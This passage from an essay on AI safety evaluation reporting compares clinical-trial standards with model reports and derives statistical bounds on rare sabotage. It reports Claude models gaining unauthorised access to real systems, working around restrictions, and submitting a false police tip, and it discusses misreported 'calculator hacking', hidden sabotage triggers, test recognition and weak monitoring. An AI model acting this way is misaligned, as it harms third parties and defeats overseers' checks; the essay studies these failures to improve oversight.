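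Limited capability also protects against some harms better than others. In a pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) argued that its general evidence about the model gave strong reassurance about harms that would take a long, reliable and well-hidden effort, but less about harms that a single action could cause. For each possible route to a catastrophe, Anthropic then stated how much reassurance came from the model's capabilities, its propensities, the company's ability to detect and respond to bad behaviour, and anything specific to that route.

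Every risk report should contain a breakdown like the pilot's. The Code requires a company to state when a justification would stop holding, which is hard to do without a breakdown because the answer depends on which part of the argument the conclusion mainly rests on. If it rests mainly on capability, the company should name the test results that would make it withdraw the conclusion. If it rests mainly on propensity, the company should explain what would make it distrust its alignment tests.

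METR had agreed with an Anthropic risk rating before, but for reasons different from Anthropic's. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report that rated the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research as very low. It found that Anthropic's survey of how staff used the model provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted a missing response to one question as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the rating based on the report alone. It agreed because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model couldn't do the research.

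METR (2026) reviewed a separate Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by the same model. It accepted the conclusion but found some of the supporting claims weak. It agreed partly because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident. An outside reviewer can reasonably rely on that evidence, but Anthropic couldn't have used it when deciding whether to release the model. "METR agrees" would be an accurate summary of all these reviews, but it would omit their most useful details, which here are the weak supporting claims and the reliance on evidence from after the release.

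### What the public version left out

Anthropic redacted its August report before publishing it. Jurkovic and colleagues read the internal version, which included examples missing from the public one. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This changes how much claims 5 and 6 can support the low rating. If monitoring is less likely to catch a misaligned model, the rating has to depend more on the model not trying or not being able to succeed. METR had little confidence in the evidence that the model wouldn't try, so the rating depended mostly on it not being able to succeed. A member of the public reading only the redacted report could not have discovered this, and could reasonably have overestimated the safeguards.

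The redacted examples were all unfavourable to Anthropic, so readers would be wrong to assume, as they often do, that the missing text probably resembled the rest. Anthropic may not have removed the examples because they were unfavourable. There are good grounds for withholding examples of weak monitoring, which could help attackers, or end up in training data and teach later models what to exploit. But the redacted text would look the same if a company were hiding embarrassing results.

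A developer can withhold the details and still be open about their effect. For instance, Alder, the imaginary developer with 300 clean runs, might write:

> We have removed four examples from this section because they could help someone avoid our monitoring. In all four, the monitoring performed worse than the published figures suggest. Without them, a reader would probably overestimate the strength of claim 5.

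This passage would not help an attacker much. METR provided something similar as an outside reviewer, and its statement was much more informative than one that only confirms receipt.

Readers still have to take METR's word for how bad the examples were. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, accepts that outsiders have to trust evaluators not to lie. But she argues that they shouldn't also have to trust evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions. If evaluators publish their evidence, other scientists can reach their own conclusions and tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra also thinks companies' present claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify, so she would rather outsiders produced new evidence than checked existing claims.

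Her argument is persuasive for most evidence but harder to apply to examples that would be dangerous to publish. It also depends on companies releasing the evidence. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in METR's November study of the company's pace of research, because it was proprietary and could have helped competitors. Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason to withhold evidence than preventing attacks, at least from the public's point of view.

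Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the October review or to veto its publication. It made no redactions, but it did comment on the draft, and Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes in response without altering their conclusions. That Anthropic allowed such a critical review to appear counts in its favour. But because it had a veto, readers can't be sure they would have heard about a more critical one.

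For the November review of the research section, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material, which is a clear improvement. Jurkovic and colleagues had started before Anthropic announced wider access for evaluators, so they expected their future work to have different terms as well. Mother Jones reports that six METR staff will get "employee-like" access, though at Anthropic's discretion.

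### Unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the incidents behind the higher rating, four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four occurred in hacking exercises built by one outside partner. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, and the evaluators thought so too, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

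The error makes the behaviour harder to interpret. Anthropic's preliminary view was that the models had shown motivated reasoning, explaining away evidence that the systems were real, and a reckless willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. It also thought the set-up had contributed. The models had been given false information, and in one case the fictional target had the same name as a real website.

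CONSORT has separate items for the treatment as planned and as delivered, and reports on AI agents need the same distinction. A developer that copied "no internet access" from the test plan into its model report would misdescribe the test if the model had in fact been connected. The developer should report what the prompt said about the network, what connection the model had, and how that connection was checked. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of as statements of fact, which may be wrong. It also asks them to confirm that each exercise can be solved, because an agent given an impossible task may look for a solution outside the permitted area.

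In October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers a wider set of cases. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that the company responded to its incidents by pausing many of the tests in which models can go online. It also began to monitor web-search tests live, since those can't run without a connection.

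In one case from July, the month for which the company had rated the risk as low, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked it as spam. The police called a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites...* (2026) covered the case.

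Other incidents took longer to find. Anthropic began reviewing transcripts on 23 July and at first dated the earliest incidents to April. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, it found the fourth case, which had happened in January. The first search had used an AI agent to save time and covered about 141,000 transcripts, but it had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic explains in its August post that its monitoring work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. For most of them, it had only reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards.

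A delay like this makes any count of incidents too low when it is published. If incidents happen once a month on average and take three months to find, about three will be undiscovered at any time. A risk report should therefore give the date of each incident and the date the company found it, so readers can estimate how many are still undiscovered.

The wording of a search result also matters. After finding the January case, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged. The scan found all four known incidents again and no others "of similar or worse severity". Finding all four is encouraging, but a scan that caught only half of such cases would still do so about 6% of the time ($0.5^4$). The phrase about severity also did not rule out milder incidents. A reader in September could easily have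 taken the result to mean that nothing else had happened, but a month later Anthropic reported the actions on government websites.

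## Where the reporting standards agree and differ

Item 27 of CONSORT requires reports of clinical trials to list all harms or unintended events. Under that rule, Anthropic's report on its transcript search would have had to include the milder incidents too. None of the AI standards has a full equivalent, although they require some things that CONSORT doesn't.

The table compares CONSORT 2025, STREAM, the EU Code and the International Network's guidance on eleven disclosures. "Required" means that a report must include the information to meet the standard. "Partly" means that the standard covers only some of the information, or has evaluators record it without requiring them to report it. In the CONSORT column, the treatment corresponds to the model, the participant to the run, and the outcome assessor to the grader.

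| Disclosure | CONSORT 2025 (item) | STREAM (criterion) | EU Code (measure) | International Network (section) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact version tested | Required (13) | Required (3(i)) | Required (7.1, 7.3) | Partly (C.3) |
| Prior registration, with a record to check | Required (2) | Partly (1(ii), 6(ii)) | Partly (1.1, 1.4) | Partly (Terminology) |
| All results | Required (26–28) | Partly (4(iii), 6(i)) | Required (7.3) | Partly (C.1.2, C.3) |
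| Excluded runs | Required (22b) | Partly (2(i), 2(iii)) | Absent | Partly (C.3, C.4) |
| Elicitation | Partly (15, 24a) | Required (3(iii)) | Required (7.3) | Partly (C.1.1, C.1.2) |
| Grading error | Partly (20a) | Required (2(iv-c), 2(v-c)) | Partly (7.3, glossary) | Partly (B.2, C.1.2) |
| Uncertainty | Required (26) | Required (4(ii)) | Partly (Appendix 3.1, glossary) | Required (C.4) |
| Raw samples | Partly (4) | Partly (1(iii)) | Required (7.3) | Partly (C.3) |
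| Conditions that would overturn the conclusion | Absent | Required (6(ii)) | Required (7.2) | Absent |
| Independent review | Absent | Partly (withheld details only) | Required (7.4, Appendix 3.5) | Absent |
| Whether the subject recognised the test | Partly (20a, 20b) | Absent | Partly (Appendix 3.2) | Partly (C.4) |

No item in the table is required by every document. All except the International Network's NAAIMES require reports to state the version tested. NAAIMES tells evaluators to record the version but does not require them to report it. All except the Code require reports to state uncertainty. The Code's glossary lists large samples and statistical significance only as ways a developer might show that a test was sound. Adding one sentence to each of these two documents would close the gaps, and disclosing a version number or a confidence interval poses no plausible hazard.

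Seven rows have at least a "Partly" in every column, but the standards often call for different things under the same heading. For raw samples, CONSORT calls for a statement of where readers can get the participants' data, STREAM for one example question with an answer, the Code for five random samples per evaluation, and the Network for evaluators to keep their logs. A developer that followed the least demanding standard in each row could publish very little.

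### What trial reports have and model reports lack

The largest gap is the lack of a public registry where outsiders could look up which tests a developer planned and check whether it reported them. STREAM, the Code and the Network all have weaker substitutes that don't allow this.

Registration matters more for AI than for drugs because AI tests are cheaper to repeat. Hopewell and colleagues cite an estimated median cost of $21.4 million for a drug company's phase 3 (large, late-stage) trial. Few companies could afford to rerun one until they got a good result, but a developer might repeat a 300-run sabotage test overnight.

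If a model sabotages 0.3% of runs, a test of 300 runs has about a 41% chance of finding no sabotage ($0.997^{300}$). If the developer runs the test three times, the chance that at least one test finds none is about 79%. Measure 7.3 of the Code forbids reporting only that test, but without a registry, the AI Office would have to learn about the other two from the developer.

A registry also lets outsiders identify and count the trials with unreported results, because each registered trial has an entry. In 2015 the World Health Organization called for key results to be public within 12 months of a trial's end, and some laws in the US, UK and Europe set the same deadline. Many results are still missing.

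CONSORT is also the only one of the four that fully covers excluded runs. Suppose Alder, the imaginary developer with 300 clean runs, had started 340 and reported only the 300 that finished. The simulated computer crashed in 25 of the other 40, and staff stopped the remaining 15 because the model seemed stuck. If deleting the dataset makes the simulation crash, all the sabotage could be in those 25 runs, which would make Alder's clean result worthless.

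STREAM requires developers to explain omitted questions, but it has no criterion for omitted runs. The Code requires all relevant results, but a developer could argue that a crashed run has no result. A single-column flow diagram would deal with this by giving the number of runs the evaluators started, lost, stopped and graded, with reasons.

Trial reports must also include harms that the researchers weren't looking for. The Code's closest equivalent is its rules on serious incidents, which the Future of Life Institute page reproduces. A developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. Such breaches include a model copying its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) out of secure storage. The first report covers the dates, the harm and the chain of events, and a later one analyses the root cause.

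That duty applies only after something serious has happened. If a model edits an off-limits file during a chemistry test, no AI standard clearly requires the developer to report it. The Code does require some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, and the Network advises evaluators to read transcripts for it and categorise what they find. Reporting these findings would help readers judge propensity claims, because a chemistry test gives a model fewer signs that its conduct is being tested.

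### What the AI standards add

CONSORT requires authors to report how they gave the treatment and how they looked for harms, but it has no item on attempts to provoke harm. Researchers can't ethically keep raising patients' doses just to provoke harm, but AI evaluators can try as hard as they like to make a model fail, so readers need to know how hard they tried.

STREAM and the Code also require developers to state what would overturn their conclusions. Clinical trial reports need this less, because readers can already see from the registered primary outcome which result would count against the drug. But a developer usually relies on many tests to judge that a risk is acceptable, and it can explain away any one of them unless it has stated which results would change its judgement.

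The Code is stricter than CONSORT about sharing raw samples, which is easier to require because simulated trajectories involve no patients whose privacy needs protecting. Trial data contain private medical information, so researchers need the patients' consent or have to fully anonymize the data, which can be difficult. For most trials, they share no data. Hopewell and colleagues also mention growing concern about fraudulent trials, which may come to light only when someone inspects the raw data.

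The Code's other important addition is independent testing. CONSORT only requires authors to disclose who paid and what role the funder played. In a survey covering 200 trials fully funded by industry, funders helped design 87% and helped analyse the data in 73%. A review of 75 methodological studies found that industry-funded research reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often as other research (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.51). Bias need not explain all of that difference, because companies may have chosen more promising drugs to test. A developer that tests its own model has at least as much control over the result as these funders did, so the Code calls for outside evaluators, with some exceptions.

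### How far the clinical analogy goes

CONSORT is for trials that compare randomised groups, and Hopewell and colleagues focus on trials with two groups. Most propensity tests have no control group, so the items on random allocation (17 to 19) and the part of item 26 on reporting a relative effect do not apply to them.

Odd behaviour is harder to interpret without a control group. If 3% of patients get headaches on a new drug and 3% get them on placebo, the drug probably isn't the cause. If a model drops important rows from a dataset in 3% of runs, and there is no comparison group, readers can't easily tell sabotage from carelessness. Evaluators could add a comparison by randomly assigning some runs to use the same dataset for a purpose the model has no reason to resist. A rate of 3% in both groups would point to carelessness. With this design, the items on random allocation would apply again,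 and software could make them easy to meet.

Item 9 needs adapting for developers who compare a new model with an old one. Part of it requires authors to state whether a trial set out to show that a treatment was better than another or merely no worse. In the second kind, called a non-inferiority trial, researchers decide beforehand how large a shortfall they would accept. A developer claiming that its new model is no more prone to sabotage than the old one needs a similar margin. If the old model sabotaged 2 of 100 runs and the new one 6 of 100, the difference would not be statistically significant. But the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1 percentage point better to 9 points worse, so the result would not justify calling the new model as safe as the old one.

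A tablet sold next year should also contain the same substance, at the same dose, as the one in the trial, whereas a developer can retrain a model or give it new tools a week after testing it. CONSORT's item 13, on the details of the treatment, therefore matters more for a model and needs adapting to cover the exact snapshot, the system prompt, the tools and the company serving it. NAAIMES warns that providers sometimes serve a degraded model, for example by storing its weights less precisely to save computing power, and that overall scores may not reveal this. CONSORT has no item on when a result stops applying. The Code's rule on updating Model Reports addresses this better.

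A trial with 300 patients also samples 300 different people, and its conclusions extend to others like them, whereas an evaluation with 300 runs tests one model in a sample of situations. Item 12a, which covers who could join the trial, should therefore cover how the evaluators chose their scenarios and which kinds they left out.

The analogy with clinical trials is weakest on blinding. Patients normally know that they are in a trial because they agreed to take part. Blinding hides which treatment they received. A patient who guesses correctly may report less pain, but the guess is unlikely to prevent a heart attack. Knowing about the trial affects both groups, so much of its influence cancels out in the comparison. A model that recognises a propensity test can change the behaviour that the evaluators want to measure, and there is no second group to cancel out the effect.

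Items 20a and 20b therefore matter more for AI, but they need adapting. Item 20b requires authors to describe how similar the treatments were, such as whether the placebo looked like the real tablet. In a propensity test, evaluators should describe, with evidence, how closely the scenarios resemble real work. Blinding the people who assess outcomes carries over almost unchanged, since a grader shouldn't know which model produced a trajectory. STREAM already requires developers to state whether human graders were blinded.

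### Who enforces the rules

CONSORT has no enforcement power and depends on journals, which can refuse a paper. Many journals don't use that power fully. In a 2014 survey of 168 high-impact medical journals, only 78 required authors to have registered all recent trials. Trial registries supply the dated records, and drug regulators can keep a medicine off the market until they have seen the evidence.

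Trial reports still contain serious omissions. Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 200 trials published in 2015. In that review, 89% of the papers included a funding statement, but half did not report the funder's role. Of the 54 trials that declared only non-profit funding, 26 also had undisclosed money from a for-profit organisation. But anyone can check a paper against its registry entry without asking permission, as Goldacre's team did.

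Developers can publish model reports without an editor's approval. If a developer ignores STREAM, anyone, including McCaslin and colleagues, can give its report a low score, but nobody can make the developer add the missing details. Nobody enforces the Network's guidance either.

The EU's AI Office can impose penalties that no journal could, including large fines. It usually acts later than a drug regulator, though, because developers don't need its approval before releasing a model. It is also short of staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, and adds that few independent evaluators are qualified to test the most advanced models.

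If a developer ran three sabotage tests and reported one, its own staff might be the only people who knew about the other two, and the Office can't ask about tests it doesn't know exist. The European Commission has set up a secure tool for whistleblowers and a separate channel for companies that build on other developers' models, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had asked for a whistleblower channel when the Code was published.

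Unlike readers of drug trials, outsiders can test a released model themselves. Measure 3.5 of the Code requires developers to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. If the evaluators follow the developer's disclosure procedure, the developer can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. A developer that reported no sabotage would therefore have to consider that others could look for it.

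## How low a rate a clean result can support

Anyone who knows how many runs a developer did can work out how often the model might misbehave without the test being likely to reveal it. Suppose a third developer, Cedar, writes 30 sabotage scenarios and runs each ten times. A grader reads every trajectory, and staff check the ones it flags and confirm no sabotage.

### The rule of three

If the model sabotages a fraction $p$ of runs and the runs are independent, the chance that all 300 are clean is $(1-p)^{300}$. At a rate of 0.1% that chance is 74%, so Cedar's result would be no surprise. At 2% it is only 0.2%. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%, and call the rate at which a clean result has exactly that chance the 95% upper bound. For $n$ runs,

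$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. For Cedar's 300 runs, the exact and approximate formulas both give about 1.0%.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" for doctors in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended that surgeons use it when reading reports of operations without complications, if the sample has more than 30 patients. A surgeon with 50 uneventful operations can't rule out a complication rate of nearly 6%.

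The probability that the true rate is below 1.0% depends partly on what the reader believed beforehand, so the bound doesn't mean that this probability is 95%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for building prior knowledge into the estimate, because a deliberately cautious bound can backfire when someone uses it in a later decision. This is good advice for a developer's own decisions. Readers of a published report start from very different beliefs, so the bound is still useful there as a figure that all of them can calculate.

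### Ten runs of one scenario are not ten independent runs

Runs of the same scenario tend to come out alike. If a model objects to the research in one scenario, it may sabotage several of the ten runs, and if it has no objection, it will probably sabotage none. Medical statisticians face the same problem when they assign whole clinics to a treatment, since patients at one clinic resemble each other. They measure the resemblance with the *intra-cluster correlation*, $\rho$, which *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* defines as the share of total variance that comes from differences between clusters. When $\rho$ is 0, one run gives no information about the others in its scenario, and when $\rho$ is 1, all ten have the same outcome.

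With $m$ runs per scenario, the *design effect* is the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of the estimated rate:

$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*. If $\rho$ is 0.5, Cedar's design effect is $1 + 9 \times 0.5 = 5.5$. Its 300 runs then give about as much information as 55 independent runs, and the bound rises from 1.0% to about 5.3%.

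Suppose, for example, that a model sabotages half of its runs in a few scenarios and none in the rest. Ten runs of an affected scenario would almost certainly expose the sabotage, so more runs per scenario add almost nothing. Thirty clean scenarios put the upper bound on the share of affected scenarios at 9.5%, and the upper bound on the overall sabotage rate is half that, or about 5%.

Adding runs to the same scenarios therefore soon stops helping. With $\rho$ at 0.5, a scenario counts for at most two independent runs, however many times it is run, so Cedar's bound could not fall below about 4.9%. If Cedar had written 300 scenarios and run each once, the bound would have been 1.0%. Alder, the imaginary developer with 300 clean runs in 15 scenarios, would have a bound of about 10% with the same $\rho$.

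A report also has to state what it counts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but didn't report how many of those were harmful. Readers can calculate an interval for the share of prompts that drew a harmful response (0.33% to 3.09%), but not for the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

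### The correlation has to be an assumption

Cedar can't estimate $\rho$ from its own results. When every outcome is zero, there is no variance within or between scenarios, and the calculation gives zero divided by zero. The formula in CDC's *Reliability of Estimates*, a guide for analysts of a US health survey, has the same problem, because it divides by a term that is zero when nobody in the sample has the condition.

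The report therefore has to state which value it assumed and why. Clinical researchers do this routinely. The protocol for *Glycaemic control for patients with severe acute brain injury*, a systematic review, sets the value at 0.1 for any trial whose figure can't be obtained. Cedar could do better by measuring how strongly something that did happen, such as refusals, clustered by scenario. Sabotage might cluster differently, but the number would have some basis.

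The report should also state how the bound was calculated. Kaur warns that putting an effective sample size into the formula for independent runs is only a rough approximation, and prefers a *beta-binomial* model, in which each scenario has its own rate of misbehaviour drawn from a smooth distribution. For Cedar, with the same correlation of 0.5, that model gives a bound of about 3.4%, while the rough approximation gives a more cautious 5.3%. Clustering weakens the result under both methods, but by different amounts, and 30 clean scenarios aren't enough to tell which bound is closer to the truth.

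### Missed cases and recognised tests

The calculation so far assumes that the grader catches every case. If its sensitivity is $s$, sabotage that happens at rate $p$ is detected at rate $sp$. The test limits only the detected rate, so the bound on the true rate is $1/s$ times as large. With a sensitivity of 60%, Cedar's 5.3% becomes about 8.9%. The value of $s$ should be the sensitivity of the whole process, which is lower if staff wrongly dismiss correct flags.

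Sensitivity is an estimate too. If Cedar planted 20 sabotaged trajectories and the grader caught 12, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity would run from about 36% to 81%, and using 36% would give a bound of about 15%. But taking the worst plausible value at every step makes the result more pessimistic than "95%" suggests, a problem that *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* raises about combining rule-of-three bounds. Using the best estimate of sensitivity and reporting its range alongside is clearer.

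Dividing by $s$ also assumes that misses are random. If the grader catches all crude sabotage but no subtle sabotage, its average detection rate of 60% doesn't apply to the subtle kind, and the clean result sets no upper limit on how often subtle sabotage occurs.

Finally, suppose Cedar judges that the model recognised 15 of the 30 scenarios as tests, and excludes them. (GPT-5.5 showed suspicion in a similar share of Apollo Research's samples.) The remaining 150 runs are equivalent to about 27 independent ones, below the CDC guide's minimum of 30 for publishing a survey percentage. The upper bound on the rate is now about 17%.

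| Assumed correlation | All 300 runs | Grader catches 60% | Half the scenarios also set aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.7% | 3.3% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 3.1% | 6.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 8.9% | 17% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 16% | 30% |

Cedar could report all of this in a short passage:

> We found no confirmed sabotage in 300 runs (30 scenarios, ten runs each). The model recognised 15 scenarios as tests, so we exclude them from the bound. If runs of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.5 and our grader catches 60% of cases, the 95% upper bound on the rate of sabotage in the other 15 scenarios is 17%.

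Few readers would think that the model sabotages 17% of its work, because they have other reasons to expect a lower rate. The figure shows how much of their confidence must come from those reasons.

The excluded scenarios may also differ from the rest. The UK AI Security Institute found that sensitive, high-stakes tasks made its tests recognisable, so the scenarios that a model doesn't recognise as tests may be the ones least likely to elicit misbehaviour.

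### One in 100,000

A rate that sounds negligible can still matter for a widely used model. A model that misbehaves once per 100,000 tasks and does a million tasks a day would misbehave about ten times a day. Dorman and Gillman (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, point out that events too unlikely for developers to see in testing can become prominent once the public uses a model.

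An upper bound of 1 in 100,000 requires about 300,000 clean runs by the rule of three, or 299,572 by the exact formula. Both figures assume independent runs and a perfect grader. With Cedar's correlation and grader, and ten runs per scenario, the same bound requires about 2.7 million runs in 275,000 scenarios.

Public test sets are far smaller. The largest of the eight that Kaur examined has 2,100 questions, so a clean result on it supports an upper bound of about 1 in 700. If the true rate were 1 in 100,000, even a test with 10,000 prompts would come out clean 90% of the time.

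Clean results can still be useful under Kaur's argument. Readers can learn a lot about common failures from AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. Suppose a reader wants to know whether a model gives harmful answers 1% or 0.5% of the time. A clean result on AdvBench multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14. If the candidate rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it multiplies them by only 1.3.

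A more discriminating test can help more than a larger one. Kaur imagines a red-teaming campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A passive test would need roughly 4,400 prompts without a failure to do the same, if unsafe models failed on 0.1% of prompts and acceptable ones on 0.05%. However, a campaign counts as one trial no matter how many prompts it contains, because the attacker chooses each prompt based on the last answer. Someone also has to measure the 90% by running the campaign against a model known to be unsafe, and Kaur finds that developers almost never report such a figure.

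### What more runs can't fix

These bounds apply only to situations like those in the test. Cedar's staff wrote the 30 scenarios by hand rather than sampling them at random from the model's real work. In principle, a model could pass any number of scenarios like these and still behave badly in most situations unlike them. Kaur compared AdvBench and another set of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The comparison covers only ordinary use, so the same prompts could still be a fair sample of what attackers send.

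A hidden trigger makes this problem worse. Suppose the model sabotages its work only when it can delete its own logs, which is possible in one of every 1,000 real tasks, so its true rate of sabotage is 0.1%. If none of Cedar's scenarios lets it delete logs, every run will come out clean, whether there are 300 or 300 million.

A model that behaves well whenever it suspects it is being tested is even harder to deal with, because that one inference determines the outcome of every run. Kaur argues that all the runs together can then provide no more information than that single change of policy.

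### Forecasting from near misses

A run has a yes or no result, but the probability of a harmful answer can be anything from zero to one. Two prompts may each produce a safe answer even though one had a one in ten chance of producing a harmful answer and the other had a one in a billion chance. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used these differences in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to forecast failures that a small test had not yet shown.

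A prompt's *elicitation probability* is the chance that it produces the behaviour. Evaluators can estimate it by sampling many answers to the prompt. If the behaviour is one specific answer, they can instead calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each word of that answer. The forecast uses the ten prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities. According to extreme value theory, which deals with the largest members of a sample, the top values of many quantities follow a regular pattern. Here, if $Q(n)$ is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds, $-\ln Q(n)$ should shrink by a constant factor each time $n$ grows tenfold.

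For example, suppose the top 1% of prompts in a 1,000-prompt test have elicitation probabilities above 0.01%, and the top 0.1% have probabilities above 0.1%. Between these two thresholds, $-\ln Q$ falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Applying the same factor for the top 0.01% and again for the top 0.001% gives 5.2 and then 3.9, a probability of about 2%. The developer should therefore expect the worst of 100,000 prompts to produce the behaviour about one time in 50, although the worst prompt in the test did so only about one time in 1,000.

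Jones and colleagues first tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast the worst of 90,000 prompts from 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were. For a safety claim, a forecast that is too low is worse than one that is too high. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of only the most dangerous ones.

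They also tested misaligned choices, which are closer to Cedar's problem. They wrote 100,000 system prompts for different jobs and personalities, then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by an average of 5 percentage points. In the cases that matter most, where no system prompt in the smaller test had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, the average error was 14 points, compared with 18 for the simpler method.

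The forecasts assume that prompts in the test and in real use come from the same distribution, so they don't help with hand-picked scenarios or untested triggers. Jones and colleagues checked them only for deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test. Multiple-choice answers may also be a poor guide to what an agent does. A long task has no single answer whose probability evaluators can look up, so Cedar would have to estimate each scenario's elicitation probability from repeated runs, and ten clean runs reveal very little about it.

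### Cheaper ways to measure rare failures

Repeated sampling can reveal harmful answers that one answer per prompt misses. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on 313 harmful requests. The model's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

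Their method gets similar estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They use *importance sampling*, which here means altering the model's internal activity so that it misbehaves often, sampling from the altered model, and then correcting for the alteration. If the altered model has a 10% chance of giving a particular harmful answer and the original has a 0.001% chance, each occurrence counts as one ten-thousandth of a case.

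The estimates were very sensitive to wording. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million, but one of 25 rewordings raised it to 28%. A developer that tests only one wording of each scenario could therefore get a clean result that a paraphrase would overturn.

The method requires a reliable grader and access to the model's weights, which most outside evaluators don't have. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single replies from small models without separate reasoning. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes searching the space of a model's activations for rare events, which also requires internal access.

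*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare events using only the model's replies. Its method, RARETRAP, reaches a rare event in stages. If one prompt in ten produces a long reply, one in ten long replies is very long, and one in ten very long replies is extreme, then an extreme reply has a probability of 1 in 1,000, but no stage involves estimating a probability lower than 1 in 10. The paper uses this method to estimate the probability of runaway replies from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with as few as 200 queries.

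This works because length comes in degrees. To apply the method to sabotage, evaluators would need a score for how close the model came to sabotage, which is hard to define when the model does its job. The prompts are also artificial strings of words generated with the help of a second model, and Eshra and colleagues warn that their probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

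### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's approach uses real conversations instead of invented scenarios. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took anonymised ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed its last reply and had the new model write a replacement. They counted how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred and, after release, compared the resulting forecasts with real traffic. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the replayed ones as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and nearly 100% of conventional evaluations.

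OpenAI's summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. The largest miss for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate than assuming every rate would match the previous model's, although they were usually more accurate for behaviours whose rates changed by half or more.

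Williams and colleagues call the GPT-5.4 forecasts preregistered in their summary. In the full paper, they add that they revised the forecasts after the model's release but before any of them had looked at the outcomes. The revision was legitimate, and readers can judge it because the team published the results for both versions.

The paper also states a clean result well. Williams and colleagues predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT traffic at a rate of about 0.003% (1 in 35,000) or more, and an audit of roughly 700,000 real replies found none. The rule of three would have given a bound of about 1 in 233,000. They chose a weaker bound because they assumed that the audit would notice a new behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and because they allowed for up to ten new behaviours at once. They state both assumptions, though the evidence for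 the first is thin, since it comes from one fairly common behaviour, calculator hacking, which the audit found in older data.

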